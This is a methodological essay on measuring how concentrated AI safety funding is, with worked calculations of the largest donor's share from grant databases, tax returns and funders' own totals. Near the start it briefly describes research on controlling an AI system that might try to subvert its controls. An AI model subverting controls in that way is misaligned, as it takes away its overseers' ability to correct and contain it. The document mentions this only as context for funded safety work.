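# Measuring How Concentrated AI Safety Funding Is, and How That Has Changed

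## What is measured, and who the funders are

AI safety funding is money for research, policy work and training meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Private donors have supplied much of it since the mid-2010s, and one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has given more than anyone else. The concentration of this funding is the degree to which it comes from a few sources. The simplest measure is the top-donor share, which is the largest donor's money in a year divided by all the money counted for that year. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which money to attribute to that donor and which to include in the total.

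Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal from the field's largest grantmaker, sorts the field's work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility covers tools such as Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability. A Stanford researcher built it with grant money, and testers now run it on new models before release. Safeguards include methods like those of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that looks for ways to keep an AI system's work safe even if the system tries to subvert the controls on it. Capacity mostly means training people, for example by pairing early-career researchers with mentors.

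Little of this work has a paying customer. Coefficient Giving points out that companies have little commercial reason to produce public data on AI progress, and the same is at least as true of a free course for newcomers or a think tank's policy paper. AI companies do pay for safety research on their own models, and governments have begun to fund some. But few other funders were making AI safety grants when one small-grants fund started in 2017, according to *Closing the LTFF*, an August 2026 announcement by the fund's managers.

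### Four roles in one grant

Money often passes through several organisations before a researcher spends it, and published lists record it at different points. In December 2023 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, awarded $5,026,513 to Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), which runs several pooled charitable funds. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* credits the recommendation to Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some of the money covered running costs, and the rest went to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and a sister fund to regrant. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that during the same period the LTFF granted $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about fifteen websites and other projects for people interested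 in AI safety.

The donor in this example was the couple whose wealth paid for the award. Open Philanthropy was the grantmaker, since its staff chose EA Funds. The LTFF was a regranting fund, which passed donated money on as further grants, and its managers decided on each one separately. One manager strongly supported this application, two others who had examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard, and the grant went through on a vote. Alignment Ecosystem Development was the recipient, but it received the money through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor (a body that receives and administers grants for projects). A list may therefore show Ashgro's name instead.

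Adding the Good Ventures list to the LTFF list therefore counts some of that $99,330 twice. The two lists don't show how much, because the LTFF pooled its donors' money. For scale, Open Philanthropy contributed about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

A newer example is BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that appears in grant lists as both a recipient and a grantmaker. It received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its *Grants* page now shows about $12 million awarded to small projects and career changers in AI safety and biosecurity.

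### The main funders

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are by far the largest funders. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna have given more than $5 billion to all causes through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants, and its *Our Structure* lists the Good Ventures Foundation among several legal entities that then award them.

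Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the other individual donor with a long record. Much of his money moves through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects applications, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and the donors pay. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of its main round in 2026. Tallinn's giving differs from SFF's total. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million of grants from his own donations in 2024, compared with $41 million on SFF's chart for that year.

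Three other bodies mainly direct other people's donations. The LTFF specialised in small, early grants, often to individuals. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and August 2026, when it closed and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. Longview Philanthropy, founded by the barrister Natalie Cargill in 2018, advises wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), started by the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang in 2023, pools money from several donors to fill urgent funding gaps.

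Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on AI policy and also makes grants. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research, some of it on safety. The newest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them.

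Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that itself handles small grants, gives rough sizes for all of these. Several of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money may appear in more than one row.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
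| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| FLI | 7.1 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

### Who uses the figure

Coefficient Giving presents the concentration of funding to prospective donors as a reason to give. It tells them that it and Good Ventures are a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and that new funders can correct its blind spots and support groups that Good Ventures will not. Coefficient Giving advises such donors, so it has an interest in the argument, though the admission is unflattering.

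Concentration matters to recipients because a funder might leave. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. This limit works like a matching scheme, because each extra dollar from elsewhere lets them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. The LTFF went further and began distancing itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to make funder and grantee more independent of each other. A varied list of backers has also become something to advertise. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a research nonprofit's account of its 2025 fundraising, names five principal supporters in its summary.

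Critics of the main funder argue that too few people decide what the field does, citing the claim that one donor supplies most of the field's money. Its defenders can accept the number and reply that the funder's share is large partly because it gave early. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation's early AI bets "have aged really well".

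A critic worried about who decides what gets funded should group grants by grantmaker. A recipient worried about a donor's fortune shrinking should group them by donor, and check how much each donor contributes to its own budget as well as to the field's.

### A fraction with choices in both halves

The top-donor share is L / (L + O), where L is the largest donor's money and O is everyone else's. Because L appears in both the numerator and the denominator, some mistakes matter much less than others.

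If we treat everything Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 as one donor's money for now, Manifund gives three candidates for L. The public lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly, add up to $409 million. The AI fund alone comes to $324 million. Coefficient Giving itself says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The other rows of the table sum to about $164 million, so the share is 71%, 66% or 68%, respectively. Reducing L by $85 million, from $409 million to $324 million, lowers the share by only five percentage points because the total shrinks too.

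Moving money from L to O changes the share nearly three times as much as the previous adjustment, though the sum is almost the same. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that over $200 million of its giving that year came from donors other than Good Ventures, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. If the same fifth applied to its AI grants, which is a guess, about $82 million would move from L to O. The total would stay at $573 million, and the share would fall from 71% to 57%.

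O is also incomplete. Manifund gives no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund in Britain and Sweden, but Astralis says in a job advertisement that it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that was deployed in 2025, the 71% would fall to 68%.

The worst errors in calculating a funder's share come from using a numerator and denominator that cover different kinds of spending. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding commitments in 2024. Its appeal to donors a year earlier estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies a field of $450–750 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a share of 22–37%, far below the 2025 figures. Although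 both inputs come from the same organisation, the description of the $168 million does not mention policy grants, which the field estimate may well include. "About 20 times" is also a loose basis for any denominator.

Anyone who computes the share has to settle the following points, roughly in this order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which records to collect, and what to do about gaps. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, and AISTOF publishes no annual totals at all.
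2. Which grants count as AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted that fund's recipients by hand and assigned about 86% of the money to AI, with biosecurity and other causes taking the rest.
3. Which year a grant belongs to. BlueDot's $25.6 million covers three years. As a commitment, the sum promised at approval, all of it falls in 2025; as disbursements, the sums paid out each year, it might come to about $8.5 million annually.
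4. Where to count regranted money, so that a dollar passing from Good Ventures through the LTFF appears once.
5. Whether to credit the donor or the grantmaker. SFF's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn funds $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Grouped by grantmaker, the whole sum belongs to a rival of Coefficient Giving. Grouped by donor, 46% of it joins the largest donor's total.
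6. Which index to use. The top-donor share is the same whether the remaining money comes from one rival or from forty small funders. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all funders' squared shares, separates the two cases.
7. How to check the result against recipients' own accounts. A donor with 70% of the field's money may supply all of one group's budget and none of another's.
8. Whether to add what AI companies spend on safety, and at what price. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, more than SFF distributed in 2025, though none of it is cash.
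9. Whether to add government and academic money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project holds more than £27 million from a mixed group of backers that includes Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Anthropic and Microsoft, and no published figure gives any backer's part.

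## Collecting the grant records and finding their gaps

No register of AI safety grants exists, so anyone estimating the top-donor share has to assemble one from funders' own lists, tax returns and other people's databases, all of which are incomplete. Recent grants, very large grants and grants made on an adviser's recommendation are especially likely to be missing, so a total can be badly wrong even when it includes most grants.

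### Lists that funders publish

Coefficient Giving keeps a separate grants database for each of its funds, which visitors can filter by year. The two relevant here are the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases hold the "vast majority" of grants, and entries usually appear within a few months. Staff withhold a grant if publicity could endanger the recipient or make its work much less effective. They sometimes wait for the recipient to announce a grant first, and they group some similar grants into one entry. In its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving says only that it publishes "many grants".

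A list can include the vast majority of grants and still omit much of the money. On 1 November 2026 the AI fund's page listed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Manifund found two other announced grants missing: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. If these three were the only omissions, the page listed 96% of the grants and about half of the money.

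Old entries also change. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* covers every cause in one downloadable file of 2,289 grants and lists each grant's topic, month and amount. It is easier to work with than a set of fund pages, but in November 2025 its newest entries were from June. It also can't be relied on to include the money that Coefficient Giving directs on behalf of other donors.

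The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most useful list for this purpose, because one column names the donor. Its 2026 entry for the research group Epoch AI, for example, shows $104,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $542,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. The amounts are recommendations, though, and some are conditional. A double dagger marks a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if the organisation raises money elsewhere. All of the $1.6 million listed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 was a matching pledge. Totals can also change after they are announced. SFF published a total of $64.58 million for its 2026 main round and had cut it to $63.13 million about two weeks later.

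EA Funds offers its grants database as a spreadsheet that lists the fund, recipient, purpose and amount of each grant. For the LTFF, the spreadsheet contains 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million, so about 14% of the money is missing from the spreadsheet. The two sources agree to the dollar for 2025, at 20 grants and $1,156,340, so scaling up every year by the same factor would be a mistake.

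The LTFF's payout reports add two details that aren't obvious from the spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund recommended $6.29 million in grants between May 2023 and March 2024 but paid only $5.36 million. They also report that 25 recipients, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymity. The fund's total includes these grants, but nobody outside the fund can match them to a recipient's accounts.

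FLI publishes one page of grants per year. The 2025 page, which lists eight grants, came out late, in July 2026. FLI also pays for some grants through SFF's rounds, so anyone counting FLI's grants has to read its page together with SFF's list.

### Tax returns

American charities file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and private foundations file Form 990-PF. Both forms require a list of grants, although Form 990 generally covers only organisations that received more than $5,000. Form 990-PF lists grants paid during the year separately from those approved for later payment, so it is a rare public source for both disbursements and commitments.

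Several free tools turn these filings into searchable data. OpenGrants' *What has this foundation actually funded?* (2026) offers a bulk download but leaves out payments to named individuals. This omission matters because small funders in this field have supported many people directly. Delay is a bigger problem. According to *The Dataset*, a guide to the search tool Grantmakers.io, grants that look new in the tool's results were usually made 9 to 18 months earlier, or more. Tax returns are therefore good for correcting 2023 figures but of little use for 2026.

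Tax returns also may not reveal the donor. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation legally makes those grants, so they belong in its return, where a reader can't connect them with Tallinn. Macroscopic and Astralis are European, so they fall outside the American filing system unless they give through an American affiliate.

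### Databases built from other lists

The usual starting point for the early years is the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik built to record public donations by donor, recipient, date and cause. Naik asks users to treat the data as preliminary and not fully vetted.

Trace, a newer database from Manifund, incorporates some of Naik's data. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By 1 November the total had reached $3.5 billion, so any figure quoted from Trace needs a date. Users can download all the data for free. Its sources include nearly all the lists above, several sets of tax returns, and an archived copy of the site of the FTX Future Fund, a large but short-lived funder that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022.

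Manifund acknowledges that AI assigned most of the cause labels in Trace and that some may be wrong. It also says that Trace contains guesses, marked as such, where funders don't report their giving. The entry for AISTOF totals $47 million over the fund's lifetime, but only 9% of that is itemised.

Most of these guesses concern funders other than Coefficient Giving, so deleting them lowers the recorded total for the rest of the field and raises the top donor's share, while keeping them makes that share depend on somebody's estimate. It is better to compute the share both ways and publish both results.

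Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the source of the funder table above, gives figures for whole funders. Its footnotes are more valuable than its table because they record where each number came from and when someone last checked it. Like any compilation, it can only be as current as its sources. A user of the *EA Grants Database*, another compilation, noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although one of the funder's own pages listed some. The maintainer fixed the problem only because someone had compared the two.

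### Funders without a grant list

Longview Philanthropy does not publish the dollar amounts of individual grants, and the grants it recommends may be listed under the donors' names or not at all. The only available totals come from a staff member, who said it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure, and from a job advertisement, which gives over $75 million for all causes. The only number Longview gives for its Frontier AI Fund is the 18 organisations it supported in nine months.

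Schmidt Sciences announced more than $10 million for 27 safety projects in 2025. It then added 21 projects, apparently in early 2026, without giving a funding total or a date. BlueDot gives a running total of $3.5 million for its small "rapid" grants, but the grants in its browsable list add up to $2.09 million.

Funders' statements need as much checking as their grant lists. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the fund does not seem to have given the money and that the announcement is no longer on its website. Planned funding should not be counted in the total until there is some sign of a grant.

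Still, leaving these funders out can reverse the apparent trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined the public lists of Open Philanthropy, SFF, EA Funds and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and concluded that grantmaking linked to effective altruism, the charitable movement behind many of these funders, had declined steadily since 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Another cited a memo by Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers, which covered many more funders and found growth between 2023 and 2024. The revised version added Longview, the donor network Founders Pledge and an allowance for unpublished grants, and withdrew the conclusion. It acknowledged that the corrected years are no longer comparable with the earlier ones.

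### Open Philanthropy in 2024: $63.6 million or $168 million

A January 2025 count of Open Philanthropy's public database found $63.6 million in AI safety grants for 2024, or 57% of the count's $111.2 million estimate for the whole field. Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is $104.4 million more. Using that figure instead, and leaving other funders' amounts unchanged, raises the share to 78%.

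Some of the gap is due to late publication. If the database lacked the last three months of 2024 and grants were spread evenly over the year, the full-year total would be about $85 million, or $21 million more than the count. As a high estimate, the missing grants would total $64 million if the database lacked half of the money, as the reader of *Historical EA funding data* suspected a year later.

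The remaining $41–83 million would then come from a difference in scope. The January count covered research on risks from advanced AI, whereas the $168 million also includes fieldbuilding, much of which is recorded under another heading. In June 2025 Good Ventures recorded grants to BlueDot, ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps and the career advisers Successif under "Global Catastrophic Risks". A search of only its AI topic, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", would miss all three.

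The technical safety team's total also suggests that the two counts differ in scope. Coefficient Giving puts that total at $46 million for 2024, which leaves $122 million of the $168 million for security and fieldbuilding. Even if the January count had missed every technical grant, at least $58 million of the gap would still be security and fieldbuilding money.

Scope therefore probably explains the larger part of the gap, though no published figure shows exactly how much. The count may also have included policy grants, which the $168 million may not cover. If so, the count missed more of the $168 million than the difference between the two totals.

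### The 2025 figures, and why 2026 is worse

The 2025 figure is $324.3 million on the AI fund's page, $409.3 million when the GCR fund's page is added, and $351 million in Coefficient Giving's own statement. The $85.0 million difference between the first two comes entirely from including the GCR fund.

Comparing the pages with the $351 million is harder because there are two differences of scope, and they pull in opposite directions. The AI page includes policy grants, which the statement apparently leaves out. The GCR page includes AI fieldbuilding, which the statement counts. If P is the policy money on the AI page and F is the AI fieldbuilding on the GCR page, both in millions of dollars, then

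missing grants = 351 − (324.3 − P + F) = 26.7 + P − F.

Good Ventures' entries for June 2025 give a minimum for both, provided that its topics match the two fund pages. The grants to BlueDot, ML4Good and Successif add up to $26.8 million, almost exactly the $26.7 million by which the AI page falls short. The policy grants are $8.3 million to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and $2.8 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, so at least about $11 million is missing there. A full year would contain more of both kinds, so the other rows below use guesses.

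| Policy on the AI page (P), $ million | AI fieldbuilding on the GCR page (F), $ million | Missing grants, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 27 | 11 |
| 50 | 27 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 17 |
| 100 | 60 | 67 |
| 100 | 85 | 42 |

A policy figure of $100 million is on the high side. The technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, and if all of that is on the AI page, only $167 million is left there for policy, security and everything else. It seems plausible that $10–70 million in grants is missing, at most a fifth of the $351 million. The AI page's $27 million shortfall could come entirely from a difference in scope, or the missing grants could total more than $27 million.

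The totals on the 2025 pages come closer to the funder's own total than the 2024 count did, probably because staff had had more time to add entries. The 2024 count dates from January 2025, within weeks of the end of the year it covered, while the 2025 totals date from October 2026, more than nine months after the end of 2025.

The same pages are a poor guide to 2026. On 1 November they listed $286.9 million for the year, while Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone and expected to pass $1 billion by December. *Historical EA funding data* doubled GiveWell's first half to estimate its 2025 total, which is reasonable for a funder that gives steadily, but doing the same for Coefficient Giving in 2026 would miss the August surge. Until the database catches up, Coefficient Giving's own figure is the better one to use for 2026, with a note that it is a forecast and that its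 scope differs from the fund pages.

### SFF in 2024: $19.86 million or $41 million

The January 2025 count put SFF's 2024 total at $19.86 million and classed $13.2 million of that as AI safety. SFF's own chart shows $41 million, and in this case the records account for the whole difference.

The lower figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In the S-Process, SFF's main method, assessors estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation, and software turns their estimates into proposed grants. Recommendations in that round totalled $19.01 million. SFF had already sent out the remaining $0.85 million as fast "speculation grants", beyond what the assessors later recommended.

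SFF also ran a separate round for safety mechanisms built into computer chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts that round at $4.1 million. A third route, the Initiative Committee, has no such announcement, but its 28 grants are in the full list.

| Route in 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Main S-Process round | 19.86 |
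| Chip-safety round | 4.1 |
| Initiative Committee | 16.6 |
| Total | 40.6 |

The total rounds to the chart's $41 million. The earlier count covered only one of three routes, so it missed a $4 million grant to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, that was larger than any in the main round. The list contains two identical rows of $100,000 for a chip prototype. Both payments are probably real, because deleting one as a duplicate would lower the total to just under $40.5 million, which rounds to $40 million.

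The full $41 million shouldn't count as Tallinn's AI safety funding. In the chip-safety round, FLI paid $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson paid $0.4 million. Some of the Initiative Committee's grants also have little to do with AI, such as $1 million for the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

The same check works for 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations and $0.59 million of extra speculation grants, which together round to the chart's $35 million.

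### A checking routine

1. Download every list on the same day and keep the copies. Download them again three months later, and use the changes to estimate how much of the latest year is still to come.
2. Collect the largest grants that funders and recipients have announced, and look for each one in the lists. Add any that are missing by hand, with a note of the source. This takes an afternoon and would have caught the $160 million for Resolution.
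3. Add up each funder's grants by year and compare the sum with the funder's own total. Before calling the difference missing money, write down which programmes each figure covers.
4. Check that every route is in. SFF had three in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's AI work is on at least two fund pages.
5. For years at least two years back, compare a sample of grants with the tax returns, looking especially at the year and the amount paid.
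6. Keep guesses, conditional pledges and funder-level totals in separate columns from itemised grants, and compute the share with and without each.
7. When a correction is available only for recent years, mark the break in the series. Otherwise better records will look like growth.

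## Deciding which grants count, and in which year

Once the records are collected, each grant needs a label for whether it is AI safety funding and another for which year it belongs to. Funders label their own grants differently, so a fraction calculated from their combined totals mixes amounts counted under different rules.

### How existing estimates draw the boundary

The oldest estimate is in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts by Sebastian Farquhar. He added up the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk (human extinction or something comparably bad) from machine superintelligence. An organisation qualified if it identified itself with the field or if people in the field named it. If only some of its projects were relevant, Farquhar estimated their proportion and counted that share of the budget. He excluded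 near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification and control outside this community, even though some of that research might prove useful.

Self-identification is easy to check, and it worked well enough for 2014, when two institutes did nearly all the AI safety work. It is riskier now that the label attracts money, because a group can get its grants counted by rewriting its website.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, selects grants by subject instead. It counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and the labour market. For a fund that supports several causes, McAleese counts a rough fraction of its grants. About two-thirds of the LTFF's grants seemed to concern AI, so McAleese counted $4.3 million of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023.

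Coefficient Giving reports its funding by internal team, so the apparent growth depends on which teams are counted. Its technical AI safety team gave 3.4 times as much in 2025 as in 2024, while its total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew by a factor of 2.1. The team figures also don't match the public grant pages. Coefficient Giving credits the technical team with more than 200 grants in 2025, but Manifund found only 189 for that year on the AI fund's page, even though the page is supposed to cover policy and other AI work too. Grouping similar grants into one entry may explain the difference.

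For the manual count of SFF grants mentioned earlier, the analyst used the websites of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended in 2025 to assign each one or two causes. The low estimate for a cause includes only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The high estimate adds the whole grant of every organisation that has the cause as one of its two, and the middle estimate is the average of the low and high.

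| Cause, SFF 2025 | Low, $ million | Middle, $ million | High, $ million | Middle, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.2 | 29.4 | 30.6 | 85.9 |
| Biosecurity | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

The range for AI is only $2.4 million wide, so mixed organisations are a minor problem for this funder. The analyst considered only the past two years of each organisation's work, because many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI. Each label therefore needs a date, since an organisation that counts as AI safety in 2025 may have been working on nuclear war or general disaster planning when it received a grant in 2021.

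Trace's labels, mostly assigned by AI, cover far more grants, over 4,900 by November 2026. Checking them all by hand would take weeks, but checking the hundred largest grants is realistic, and an error in one of those affects the results more than dozens of errors among $20,000 grants.

### The hard cases

The definition used here includes policy grants, and Farquhar's exclusion of near-term policy has become hard to apply. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes its campaign to bring general-purpose AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. This was lobbying over a law already in progress, so it was near-term, but it concerned the kind of system that the field worries about. It makes more sense to classify policy grants by the AI systems they concern than by how soon the policy might take effect.

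Fieldbuilding is easy to classify when the course or fellowship is about AI safety. Coefficient Giving also invites proposals for events on effective altruism and on catastrophic risks in general, and it probably lists these grants on its GCR page alongside the AI ones. Farquhar's method of estimating a proportion also works here, but it requires reading the grant descriptions.

Funders classify biosecurity grants differently. Coefficient Giving reports them separately from AI, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation includes "bio-resilience" in its AI resilience programme, the source of Manifund's forecast of $250 million for 2026. Using both funders' labels would count the foundation's biosecurity money but not Coefficient Giving's, which would understate the top donor's share. The simplest remedy is to exclude every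 funder's biosecurity grants unless they are specifically about AI, such as grants to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. BlueDot's running total for its small grants combines AI safety and biosecurity, so it needs to be split too.

General support for an organisation with a broad mission leaves the most room for judgement. FLI's report for 2022 names five grants to outside bodies, worth $3.73 million:

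- $1,113,685 to Wise Ancestors, which sequences genomes to conserve biodiversity
- $1,000,000 to the Foresight Institute, for work on hopeful visions of the future
- $1,000,000 to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- $450,000 to an AI policy programme at Berkeley
- $170,000 to a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters on nuclear weapons and AI, among other topics

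A strict rule counts only the Berkeley grant, or 12% of the money, while a generous one counts every grant except the one to Wise Ancestors, or 70%. Labelling the funder as an AI safety funder and counting all of its grants would bring the share to 100%, which would include money for genomes.

Political giving should stay out of the main total. OpenAI and Anthropic have rival super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, and Anthropic's side favours stricter AI rules. In a newsletter, Molly White calls the contest a tug-of-war between competitors and finds that AI groups more often spend alongside the cryptocurrency industry. She counted 15 races in which both industries were active, spending $26.5 million between them. Very little of that money could count as safety funding, and identifying the part that might would require judging the motives of companies with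 products to sell.

Investments in companies are harder to count. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The cash that goes into an AI safety company belongs in the AI safety total, and the donated shares belong under global health. Macroscopic also invests for profit, but if it keeps its shares it may get the money back, so counting the full price would overstate its giving. Investments therefore need their own column, with a note of who keeps the shares.

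### The 2025 share under different rules

The table shows the results for 2025 under several rules. As before, all the money Coefficient Giving directed counts as one donor's, and the other funders' totals come from Manifund unless the rule changes them.

| Rule | Coefficient Giving, $ million | Everyone else, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | 157 | 41–118 | 57–79% |
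| AI fund's page, and only the AI part of SFF | 324 | 159 | 67% |
| AI and GCR pages, others as listed | 409 | 164 | 71% |
| The same, plus biosecurity and Longview's other causes | 474 | 179 | 73% |
| AI and GCR pages, plus all of FLI's spending | 409 | 203 | 67% |

The share stays between 67% and 73% under all of these choices except the technical rule. Adding biosecurity raises it because Coefficient Giving is a large funder there as well. The last row concerns whether to count only grants or also what a funder spends on its own projects. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances*, much of it on its own policy and media work. That spending, minus anything on other causes, counts if the aim is to measure money for AI safety, but not if the aim is to measure money that other organisations can apply for.

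The technical rule has the clearest boundary but the least certain result. Coefficient Giving publishes a technical total, and Schmidt Sciences' $10 million all went to research, but the remaining funders don't separate out their technical funding. The range in the table assumes that between 20% and 70% of their $154 million was technical. The share is above 71% only if less than about 34% of that money was technical. A low figure looks more likely, because Macroscopic's only named AI programme is governance, and Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include liability laws and speed limits for AI as well as some technical work. A technical-only rule therefore probably makes the field look more concentrated.

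The same rule has to apply to the numerator and the denominator. Dividing Coefficient Giving's $157 million of technical grants by the sum of that figure and the other funders' full $164 million gives 49%, which is not a meaningful share because it limits only Coefficient Giving's total to technical grants.

### Commitment, payment and work done

An estimator can date a grant by when the funder commits the money, when the funder pays it, or when the funded work happens. Farquhar tried to date grants by when the work happened. Coefficient Giving's headline figures are commitments.

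A new funder's commitments can far exceed its payments. A September 2026 article in *Inside Philanthropy*, cited by Manifund, reports that across all its programmes the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation is about four times as large when measured by commitments as when measured by payments.

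Funders also sometimes withdraw promised grants. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth after objecting to his public statements, although an early part of the money had already gone out. Some grants are returned even after they are paid. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, and leaves out later donations because recipients had to return many of them after FTX went bankrupt.

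Following accounting rules, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Financial Statements* for 2025 record a grant as an expense when FLI makes an unconditional promise, usually when it notifies the recipient. They record a conditional grant only once the recipient has substantially met the conditions. Audited accounts therefore count commitments, but by a stricter test than most public lists use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its matching pledges as commitments, but under the accounting rules a pledge would count only as the recipient raised the matching donations.

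FLI's first large gift shows why the choice matters for the early years. McAleese records that Elon Musk donated $10 million to FLI in 2015. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which draws on the organisation's tax returns, lists only $2.1 million in contributions from all donors that year, and $10.4 million from 2015 through 2018. FLI must have recorded most of Musk's money later, unless the money went to researchers by another route.

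FLI awarded research grants in 2015, mostly through universities, whose administrators often took months to release the money, so the work came later still. Based on aggregate data, Farquhar assumed that recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% after that. Under this schedule, a $1 million award adds nothing to the 2015 total and $370,000 to the 2016 total. Counting by commitment puts the full $1 million in 2015. Farquhar warns that the schedule won't fit individual grants. It would also be a poor guide to a grant made today to an independent laboratory with staff ready to start.

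### Spreading multi-year grants

Most of the recent grants have no published payment schedule, so the usual approach is to divide the sum evenly over the grant's term. The table shows the effect for four large grants, assuming that each term begins in the year of the award. The 2025 grants are FAR.AI's $28.7 million over three years, which makes up most of the commitments announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and BlueDot's $25.6 million. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

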